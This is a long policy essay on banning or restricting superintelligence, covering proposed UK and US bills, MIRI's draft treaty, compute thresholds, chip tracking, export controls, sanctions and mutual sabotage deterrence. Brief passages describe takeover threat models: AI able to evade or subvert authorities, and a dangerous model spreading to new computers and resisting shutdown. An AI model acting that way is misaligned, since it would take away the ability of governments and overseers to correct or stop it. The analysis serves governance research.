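The British bill came from ControlAI, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by the threat it poses to the state. The term covers any AI system that could seriously damage the United Kingdom's security because it can neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The draft also regulates three kinds of "precursor":

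- Resources, starting with computing power. Designated suppliers would have to keep a register of their customers, and every supplier would have to report suspected offences.
- Skills, namely hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, when a system can do these things without meaningful human direction.
- Accelerants, starting with automated AI research, which the draft bans outright.

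| | Sanders–Casar bill | ControlAI's draft | Scher and colleagues' treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden system | Matches or exceeds humans in many fields, or could disempower humanity | Could seriously damage national security by defeating the authorities | Could plan and carry out humanity's destruction |
| Earlier restrictions | Pause on advanced development until a regulator has rules | Duty to avoid improving dangerous skills; ban on automated AI research | Ban on large training runs and on some research |
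| Punishment | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of companies | Up to life in prison; for companies, a fine of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | National penalties for people; sanctions or disruption against states |
| Reach | United States, with a duty to seek agreements abroad | Activities in the United Kingdom, with a similar duty | Worldwide |

The British draft could affect developers long before they approached superintelligence. Work designed to meaningfully improve a model's hacking skill would count as helping to develop superintelligence. If such an improvement happened by accident, a court would presume that the work had carried a substantial risk, but the prosecution would still have to show that the developer had handled that risk unreasonably. A company that trains models to find security flaws by breaking into systems would have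 good reason to worry. The draft also states that intending to produce benefits is no defence.

Both bills have poor prospects. Private member's bills like Sobel's very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the government to support it, but the government did not consider a ban the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Axios found it unclear how much support it would attract.

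A law in one country would not achieve much. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. A pact between the two countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. ControlAI accepts this limit and, in *UK ASI Draft Bill*, describes domestic prohibition as a first step towards an international agreement.

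### Defining a system before it exists

The words "match or exceed" in the summary make the American ban broader than its title suggests, because a system that only equals human performance across the board is AGI by the usual definition. The sponsors' press release describes the banned systems as ones that "surpass" human intelligence, so a system exactly at the human level might be legal under that wording but would be illegal under the summary's.

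The definition may cover existing systems, depending on which humans a court compares them with and how many tasks it counts as a "broad range". Today's leading models outperform an ordinary adult at programming, mathematics, translation and many exams. If the comparison is with ordinary adults, a prosecutor could plausibly argue that the permanent ban applies to products already on sale. The argument is weaker if the law means the best human expert in each field. The clause about systems that someone could easily modify strengthens the argument, since developers routinely improve a model after its main training.

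The bill's structure suggests a narrower reading of the permanent ban. A temporary pause on advanced AI would have little purpose if the ban already covered every advanced system, so a court might infer that the sponsors meant the ban to cover only systems beyond the present frontier. Drafters should define the ban's scope explicitly, because a mistake about it could send someone to prison for 20 years.

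Nobody can apply the definition with confidence before a system is trained. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what systems can do, but they concede that no one can reliably predict a new system's abilities before training. A developer might therefore find out that a system was illegal only after building it. It is even harder to test whether a system could disempower humanity, because evaluators cannot let it try.

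MIRI's draft treaty has an equally untestable definition of superintelligence but doesn't rely on it. It treats any unauthorised breach of its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors only have to establish how much computing power a developer used, or which methods. This is a better legal design, although its value depends on whether those limits correspond to danger.

### Choosing a measurable trigger

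Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would restrict training runs by the number of computing operations they use. It would forbid runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Developers could train smaller models freely. A separate limit of 10^23 operations would apply to further training of models that existed before the treaty. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 operations, and anyone could download many of them. Nobody could recall those models, but governments could still prevent large modifications to them.

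Other advocates would allow much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on verifying AI agreements, compares eight proposals, four of which specify a prohibited level of training. One sets it at 10^24 operations, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The strictest limit is a thousandth of the loosest, so people who support a compute-based ban may disagree about whether it should stop the models of 2024 or only future ones.

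A disclosure in December 2026 makes the looser limits look doubtful. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A limit of 10^27 would have allowed all of those models with at least a tenfold margin. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes the later stages of training and calls it bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. One reply points out that the largest models may have used more, since McCandlish said only "most". Even so, anyone who considers those Claude models close to dangerous would need a limit below 10^26.

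A ban with a fixed compute limit would also affect more companies as large training runs become common. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028.

Another possible trigger is pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), describes a November 2026 proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Each company would commit to limits based on loss and other measurements, and would refuse to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone. Loss falls when a developer finds a better algorithm, so a limit on loss could catch an efficient model that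 a compute threshold would miss. But loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. An inspector would also need access to the model to measure loss, whereas a count of chips gives a rough ceiling on compute.

### Locating the chips and monitoring training

Under MIRI's plan, governments would have 120 days to find and register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which are commonly used for AI. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners could keep their chips, but would have to house any cluster above this limit in a declared facility that inspectors can visit.

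New AI chips would be easier to track than chips that buyers already own, because a few companies dominate their production. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them. Governments could follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre. For chips already sold, Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily locate a site with 100,000 H100s and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

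At a declared facility, anyone planning a training run above 10^22 operations would have to submit the code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, and could require methods from an approved list. Between such runs, inspectors would check that the chips were only running existing models. Training requires much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing models to run. Inspectors would also use cameras, take power readings and repeat declared jobs. Chips that can securely report on their own use may need another two to five years of development. Where no check was good enough, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

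Someone could try to evade the ban by training in secret. A single cluster just within the 16-chip limit would be poorly suited to this, because it would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. But if someone could link a hundred such clusters without losing any efficiency, the 1,600 chips would reach 10^24 operations in about a week and 10^26 in two years. The chips would cost roughly $50 million at 2025 prices, which many governments could afford, and Scher and colleagues are not confident of finding sites of about that size.

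In practice, distributed training loses some efficiency, and a secret project needs people as well as chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Intelligence agencies might notice if some of them disappeared into a military laboratory, and the treaty would offer asylum to anyone who reported a violation. It is therefore reasonable to think that a large hidden project would eventually be discovered, but there is less reason to think that inspectors would find it within two years.

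Another weakness of the draft is that the United States or China could veto an emergency inspection of a suspected site on its own territory, because these inspections require consensus on an executive council whose first members are those two countries. Each would keep its own intelligence services as a substitute, so the plan relies heavily on ordinary spying.

Some critics worry more about monitoring than about cheating, because a state that tracks chips and researchers could misuse that power. Scher and colleagues reply that the current course is worse, since perhaps one to ten people could control the first superintelligence. That argument is convincing if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it. If it is many decades away, the public would live with the surveillance for a long time before getting any benefit from it.

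### Algorithmic progress and restricted research

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power, so a fixed limit on computing power becomes less strict over time. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Compounded over two years, that is a 9-fold reduction at the low estimate and a 3,600-fold reduction at the high one.

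| Operations needed today | After two years of 3-fold gains | After two years of 60-fold gains |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^20 |
| 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

Suppose a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, more than most of the 2026 Claude models used. In two years at the low rate, training an equivalent model would still take more than ten times MIRI's limit, and a legal 16-chip cluster would need about 22 years to do it. At the high rate, the same cluster could do it in about three weeks, which would make chip tracking almost useless against models that capable.

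A capability that now needs 10^26 operations would fall below the 10^24 limit in about four years and two months at the low rate, or about 14 months at the high rate. The ban's effectiveness depends more on which rate is right than on most choices its drafters could make.

Regulators could respond by lowering the limit. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could do this, and in an emergency the director of MIRI's treaty organisation could change limits immediately for 30 days. But each reduction brings more people under supervision. Scher and colleagues accept that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if progress continued, and they consider monitoring these computers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

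The treaty would address this mainly by restricting research into better training methods for general-purpose systems, training across scattered clusters, and improvements to AI chips. One reason is steady progress, and another is that a single breakthrough can arrive with little warning, as happened with the transformer, the design behind modern language models. By one estimate, the transformer cut the required computation about 7-fold, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the slower rate. A completely new approach to AI might need far less computing power and make the threshold irrelevant.

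Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and would try to keep the restriction narrow. Governments would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organisations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how states could check one another's compliance, but leaves open which research should be restricted. This will be hard to decide, because a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general-purpose one.

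The restriction on research is probably the weakest part of the plan, because a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new approach almost anywhere, whereas a data centre needs a building and a large electricity supply. The restriction would still slow progress, since most researchers want to obey the law, publish and keep their jobs. Barnett points out that it would work much less well once AI systems could do the research themselves. ControlAI's draft addresses this by making automated AI research a crime with the same maximum penalty as building superintelligence, but Barnett reports that AI companies are already racing to automate it.

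### Punishing breaches

Long prison sentences might deter executives but have no direct effect on foreign governments, so MIRI's treaty would include separate measures against states, starting with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, members could take stronger action to disrupt a dangerous project.

Severe penalties can also discourage people from admitting accidents. ControlAI's draft tries to avoid this by reducing liability for those who took the required precautions and then report themselves. This is sensible because a developer may not know what a system can do until after training.

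Both bills also provide for destroying the forbidden system. A court or agency can destroy the copies it finds, but nobody can yet prove that no others exist, so the danger may remain even after the developer is punished. The threat of punishment therefore has to deter developers before they train the system, which is another reason to use a trigger they can check in advance.

### Lost benefits and the surge after a ban

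A ban does less harm if people can keep using the AI they already have. MIRI's treaty would allow this and encourage specialised work on medicine, materials, climate and robotics. For safe purposes such as self-driving vehicles, regulators could also approve training runs above the limit. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would still give up useful capabilities and hurt industry and financial markets.

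Their answer addresses the loss of existing products well, but it is much weaker on the loss of cures that only future general-purpose systems might find. The only adequate reply to that objection is that the risk is large enough to justify losing those cures.

Critics also fear that AI capabilities would jump suddenly when a ban ended. If research continued during a two-year pause and made training three times as efficient each year, the same chips could then train a model that would have needed nine times as much computing power before the pause. Companies that had kept buying chips could make an even larger jump. The summary of the Sanders–Casar bill mentions no limit on chip purchases and does not say whether "advanced AI development" includes research on algorithms, so such a jump might well follow its pause.

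MIRI's plan is less vulnerable because it restricts both research and chip design, and lets the executive council cap annual chip production. It would also end when certain conditions are met rather than on a fixed date. Those conditions could include a consensus that alignment methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, internationally monitored project to continue development. Governments could then raise the compute limit in steps.

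A surge could also come from a country that abandons the treaty. If governments destroyed their AI chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using AI, and accepted that a defector could then move faster. Every version of the plan either gives up some of AI's benefits or makes a sudden breakout more dangerous.

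### How governments could lose the option

Someone who finds a ban premature might still want governments to be able to impose one later. Barnett asks what could take that ability away. Barnett assumes a regime like MIRI's treaty, with a compute threshold, monitored data centres, chip tracking, restricted research and international verification. People could keep running existing models, because Barnett assumes that these are not "catastrophically dangerous". A model meets that description if it could cause a catastrophe directly, if it could substantially help to build another model that would, or if someone could modify it to do either.

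Barnett identifies 15 pathways by which governments could lose the option, sorts them into four groups and judges how reversible each one is.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware governance | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Subversion of chip monitoring |
| Threshold erosion | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | None |
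| Dangerous models | Development; public release; release of autonomous models | None | None |
| Political feasibility | None | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes | Company influence; refusal of verification; weak deterrence |

Inference scaling means getting better results by running a model for longer. Like algorithmic progress, it is almost impossible to reverse because nobody can make researchers forget a method. A dangerous model is similarly hard to eliminate, since copies may survive any attempt to delete it. If the model could also spread to new computers and resist shutdown, governments might consider desperate measures. Barnett mentions a study by the research organisation RAND that explored high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. The pulses might fail because some data centres have shielding.

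The pathways also make one another worse. Untracked chips are more useful to a secret project when algorithms are efficient, and states are more likely to refuse inspections when inspectors must visit smaller clusters. Restraint also becomes politically harder as people and businesses come to depend on AI.

These classifications are Barnett's judgments, and the paper does not estimate how likely each pathway is. Its assumption about existing models may be the first part to go out of date. If a current model can do a substantial share of AI research, it meets the paper's definition of catastrophically dangerous, and governments would have to control the running of models as well as their training.

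For now, Barnett recommends measures well short of a halt:

- Track existing chips, require new ones to report their location securely, and steer small customers towards renting computing power instead of buying chips.
- Use export controls to keep chip manufacturing in a few places.
- Fund methods for telling whether a chip is training a model or running one.
- Require companies to report their models' capabilities, safety incidents and chip stocks, and protect whistleblowers.
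- Begin exchanging information between the United States and China.

Barnett considers the cost of these steps relatively small, and they resemble the preparations *Radical Optionality* advises, so many opponents of a ban could support them. But none of the five directly prevents any of the pathways Barnett calls almost impossible to reverse. Chip tracking doesn't stop researchers from finding better algorithms, and a reporting rule doesn't stop a company from training a dangerous model. The measures keep a ban possible, but a government must still impose it in time, and Barnett warns that there may be no clear signal before it is too late.

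## Holding states to an agreement by treaty, trade restriction and threat

A government that bans advanced AI in time controls only its own territory, so a lasting restriction needs the cooperation of states with strong reasons to refuse. Other governments can press those states with treaties, trade restrictions and threats, or offer them something in return for cooperating. Governments have used all of these methods before, but rarely for AI.

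### What treaties have achieved

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, an international lawyer at York University in Toronto, and colleagues published the first systematic review of whether treaties do what their drafters intended. Hoffman says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the team reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Only 82 could be included in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies.

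Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman cite the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which studies linked to worse human rights practices and more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

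The team also compared four features that drafters can include in a treaty: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency rules and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement seemed to improve results. Enforcement here means that a court, committee or other authority can impose a specific penalty, as co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without penalties, perhaps because members lose business if the treaty collapses.

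Inspections may still be necessary, since a breach can't be penalised until someone detects it. But the result counts against proposals that provide only for sharing information.

Small negotiations, especially those with fewer than about five countries, did better than large ones. The effects were largest around signing, much smaller at ratification and absent once a treaty came into force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that negotiations may change behaviour more than the resulting law does. An AI treaty might have to last for decades, so an effect that fades soon after signing would be a serious weakness.

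There are several reasons not to apply these averages directly to AI. Few of the studies concerned security, and the review left out agreements between only two countries, including the Soviet-American arms treaties, which are the closest parallel to a pact between the United States and China. The team also had to compare very different outcomes, so it converted each result to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. This measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, so a small effect in a huge data set can score higher than a large effect in a small one. The method therefore favours trade, which produces plenty of data, over security, where a war that a treaty prevented leaves no data.

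The enforcement result could also be misleading, because nobody assigned penalties to treaties at random. Governments that already intend to comply may be more willing to accept penalties, so a treaty with penalties may look effective because of who joined rather than because of the penalties.

Similar doubts surround the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* uses imaginary countries to explain the difficulty. One never wanted the bomb and signs gladly. Another wanted it and signs under pressure, but inspectors and the fear of sanctions then prevent it from building one. Researchers can't tell these countries apart, because a government that wants the bomb has good reason to hide that. Some sceptics, whose case appears in CSIS's *Has the Nuclear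 Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, conclude that the treaty only screens out states that intend to proliferate. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) replies that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them.

In 2016, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu compared members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with similar non-members, taking into account how likely each had been to join. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, against 1.14 percent for a member. If those chances stayed constant, about half of non-members would start a weapons programme within ten years, compared with about 11 percent of members. According to CSIS, hidden motives could still distort the estimate, but they would have to be very strong to reverse it. The best evidence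 on this treaty is much more encouraging than the average for security treaties.

### Four earlier restrictions

Averages also don't show why particular agreements succeeded or failed. Four restrictions on dangerous technologies differed in how much states wanted the technology, whether others could detect cheating, who bore the burden, and what happened to those who cheated.

| Restriction | Value of the technology | Could others see cheating? | Who paid? | What followed a breach? |
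|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons (1972 convention) | Low for most armies, which considered the weapons unreliable | Rarely; the convention has no inspectors | Each state gave up its own programme | Very little |
| Chemical weapons (1993 convention) | Low to moderate | Often; inspectors visit stockpiles and chemical plants | Mostly the owners, with foreign help for Russia and Syria | For Syria, air strikes and the loss of its vote |
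| Ozone-depleting chemicals (1987 Montreal Protocol) | High commercially, until substitutes arrived | Yes, from air samples and trade records | Rich countries helped poorer ones through a fund | Warnings and help to comply, with loss of trade in reserve |
| Nuclear weapons (1968 treaty) | Very high | Usually, because production needs large plants and rare material | Members got civil nuclear technology, and some got an ally's protection | Sanctions, isolation and sometimes bombing |

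The biological weapons convention has the worst record of the four. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. Research on AI algorithms is similarly easy to hide and has legitimate uses. AI is also far more useful to a state than anthrax, so states would be more tempted to cheat on a treaty restricting AI research.

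The chemical weapons convention is a better precedent for inspecting data centres, because its inspectors routinely visit private factories. By 2023 its members had destroyed all the chemical agents they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of US air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, which other countries helped remove and destroy. Syrian forces later used chemical weapons again. The threat and the help eliminated most of the arsenal Syria had declared, but not whatever it had hidden.

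Under the Montreal Protocol, countries have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covers. Like AI chips, those chemicals came from a few large companies and had many civilian uses, but most had good substitutes that the same companies could sell, which advanced AI lacks. Scientists could also detect cheating from air samples, which would not reveal a secret AI training run. When emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, rose after 2012, scientists noticed the increase and traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

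Nuclear weapons resemble advanced AI most closely in their military value and their dependence on large facilities. More than 20 states have considered acquiring them since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970, but of those only India, Pakistan and North Korea have them today, according to *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026) from SWP, a German foreign policy institute. The treaty's core bargain is that states give up the bomb because they expect their neighbours to do the same. That bargain has survived three failed review conferences in a row because nearly all governments still want the number of nuclear states to stay small.

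The NPT lets five powers keep their weapons, so its success consists mostly of restraining other countries. An AI agreement would have to restrain the countries leading in AI. The agreements that limited the largest nuclear arsenals have done less well lately, and the last of them, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The NPT is therefore better evidence that Brazil or Saudi Arabia would stay in an AI treaty than that the United States and China would.

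### Export controls

Instead of waiting for a breach and punishing it, a government can deny a rival the means to build advanced AI. The United States restricts sales of the best AI chips to China for this purpose. (In June 2026 it also used export controls against an American developer, which is a separate matter.)

Until 19 November, a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the US rule that closed this route. Exporters now need a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. They also need one to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the US government fears the chips will be diverted to China, unless the buyer is a qualifying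 American company.

Smuggling shows why the government wanted the extra rules. The research firm SemiAnalysis says its data show that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws about 1.5 kilowatts, that is roughly a million chips, ten times the largest number Barnett gives for training a frontier model. Weak enforcement was part of the problem. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis, cites reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore firm suspected of supplying Chinese customers, after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted the department. Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities only after the affair became public.

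The controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Rhodium Group estimates the ratio of US computing power to that of Chinese firms in 2030 under two American policies. Under the first, Chinese firms can rent American chips through large US cloud companies. Under the second, the United States enforces the controls strictly, stops the smuggling and withdraws licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China.

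| American policy | US advantage in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | US advantage in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent through US cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls give the United States a larger advantage in both columns, but a successful Chinese chip industry would wipe out most of the gain. If the controls cause that industry to succeed, as critics such as Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang argue, the proper comparison may be between the top left and bottom right cells, which are both 5. The effect is more certain in the short run. Rhodium Group expects strict enforcement to double the gap in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes Chinese analysts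 who concede that tighter controls could partly constrain access to advanced computing power.

Another drawback is retaliation. China restricted exports of rare earths, which many industries need, during its 2025 trade dispute with the United States. It has also drafted export controls on AI. AsiaOne reported in October 2026 that the draft covers 23 technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, and that the commerce ministry said one aim of the draft was to prevent misuse. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it would not affect the Chinese models that anyone can already download. Rhodium Group thinks fear of retaliation will help keep Washington from fully committing to either policy.

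It is also unclear how much these controls improve safety. The November rule depends on where a company is based and on the risk of diversion, so a Chinese developer apparently gains nothing under it by taking better precautions. This slows China without making any demand of it or giving it a reason to be careful. Rhodium Group relates a better argument, which it attributes to Anthropic and others, that the United States can slow its own development only if China slows down as well. On that view, a lead is useful because it gives the leader time to be cautious. Whether the United States would use the time that way or race further ahead depends on American policy, and no export rule can settle it.

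### How often sanctions succeed

MIRI's draft treaty would use sanctions against states that break the rules. The most cited estimate of how often sanctions succeed comes from Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud* reports that they counted 40 successes in 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, or about a third. For sanctions that began after 1973, the rate was only 24 percent.

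The political scientist Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, accepted only five of the 40 successes. In Pape's view, force had decided 18 of the others, the target had made no such concession in eight, six were not economic sanctions, and three were unclear. This lowers the success rate to about 4 percent.

The two sides disagree largely about what to count. An essay in Cato Unbound defends counting sanctions as a success when they achieve only part of what the sender wanted, because total victory is rare in diplomacy. *Success and Failure in Foreign Policy* (2000) points out that nobody can call a success rate of 35 percent low without comparing it to something, and other policies may fail just as often. More data have not settled the matter. *A meta analysis of determinants of success and failure* examined 37 studies and found that their results varied with the data, the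 statistical controls and even the authors' characteristics.

All these figures may understate the power of sanctions, because a government that expects to give in often does so when first threatened. The recorded cases therefore include disproportionately many stubborn targets.

For AI, though, Pape's strict standard is probably closer to the right one. A country that closes half of its unauthorised data centres has made a real concession, but the other half may be enough to build the system that the treaty forbids. The US think tank CNAS (2019) notes that rivals defy sanctions more than allies do, because they expect further conflict and don't want a reputation for backing down. That makes sanctions a poor tool against China. They should work better on the friendly countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines, and their best use may be to keep those suppliers compliant.

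### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

A more drastic proposal is to threaten the project itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument in reply to critics. It goes roughly like this:

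1. A state with sole control of a superintelligence could quickly develop weapons that overwhelm its rivals, perhaps including their nuclear forces.
2. Rivals cannot rely on a promise that it will use the system peacefully, and they would also suffer if it lost control.
3. They are able to sabotage the project. Frontier AI needs enormous data centres that are hard to put underground, most laboratories have poor security, and the chip supply chain is fragile.
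4. They therefore threaten to do so, beginning with covert sabotage and escalating if necessary to open cyberattacks, physical strikes and wider hostilities.
5. Each state expects this response and avoids the most alarming kind of project. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human help.

Under the proposal, governments would also try to prevent an accidental war by explaining in advance how they might escalate, continuing to discuss what they consider unacceptable, and eventually letting one another verify what happens in data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the arrangement would hold for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable one.

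Critics doubt that a government could tell when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which American officials see China stockpiling chips and order an attack, when China is only preparing a national cloud service. A government could just as easily overlook a real advance. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a capable model built with relatively few resources, and a rival who watched only chips and buildings would miss that kind of advance. Closer observation requires spying, which a state could also use to steal the technology and catch up.

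Even with perfect intelligence, a state would struggle to tell when a rival had crossed the line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that AI systems will take over research gradually, so a developer can approach full automation in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence often works without precise lines. American generals, for example, have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and rivals still seem unwilling to test the threshold. But ambiguity is much less of a problem when the forbidden act is easy to see. Everyone would notice if the US power grid went down, whereas automated research takes place inside a company's own computers. Rhodium Group thinks fully autonomous AI research is not yet possible but may be near, so the question may soon be a practical one.

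MIRI also doubts that sabotage can stop a project, because developers can go back to the last good copy of the model. The Stuxnet worm, which attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, each side often sabotaged the other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but did not stop them.

The threat of delay may not deter a state much. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observe that a state which halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well continue. To take invented numbers, suppose a project costs 1 and would bring its owner a benefit of 50, while stopping brings nothing. Continuing is worthwhile unless sabotage has at least a 98 percent chance of success. If the project also carries a 5 percent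 chance of a war in which the state would lose 500, sabotage needs only a 48 percent chance of success to make stopping the better choice. Because a small risk of war adds so much deterrence, MIRI expects the scheme to drift towards threatening targets unrelated to AI.

Nuclear deterrence relies on such a threat of ruin. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for V*, the value a state must place on winning before a nuclear first strike becomes worthwhile:

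V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is a fixed cost. With I at 1 and D at 100, V* is about 12 if the strike has a 90 percent chance of working and 910 if it has a 10 percent chance. Submarines and other hidden weapons keep π low, so each side is safe if it waits. The paper argues that an AI race offers no such safety, because the loser cannot retaliate against a rival with superintelligence and also suffers if the winner fails to control its system.

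Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from Cold War nuclear deterrence, and they say it depends on acting first, not on retaliation. This answers Wildeford's objection, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, that a victim may not know who attacked it or be able to hit back. But waiting was safe during the Cold War because states could retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state that believes it has only a short time to act may attack on poor evidence.

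Their own comparison is with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. Later events have made that a less encouraging precedent. By the time SWP published its assessment in August 2026, the United States and Israel had fought a war with Iran and bombed declared nuclear sites where inspectors had found no sign that Iran was diverting material. SWP warns that the attacks could give other states a reason to leave the NPT. A country gains little from accepting inspections if it expects to be bombed anyway, and a data centre inspection scheme would face the same problem.

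Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even without their proposal. This is a fair point, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that an open race also raises the risk of escalation. It considers deterrence useful for gaining time to solve technical problems, but probably temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep changing what rivals have to watch. Both sides can support changes that give everyone longer to react. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at chip factories or at the concentration of chips in data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that states let one another monitor their projects and limit their AI infrastructure, so that a breakout would take longer. With those changes, MAIM would look much like MIRI's treaty with sabotage as the last penalty.

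### Reassuring and paying states

A threat works only if the target believes it will be safe if it complies. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes that the United States decide not to threaten its adversaries' existence, even if it acquires AI that would let it do so. Making them somewhat more confident of their safety might be enough to avert a preventive war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also recommends mutual restraint and assurance over threats of war. But governments break such promises. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in 1994 in return for Russia's pledge to respect its borders, and Russia later invaded.

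A state that is harder to defeat can rely less on promises. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States strengthen its defences against AI-enabled attacks and make its AI industry more resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it down. This could make a panicked first strike less likely, but it would not directly reduce the risk that a developer loses control of its own system.

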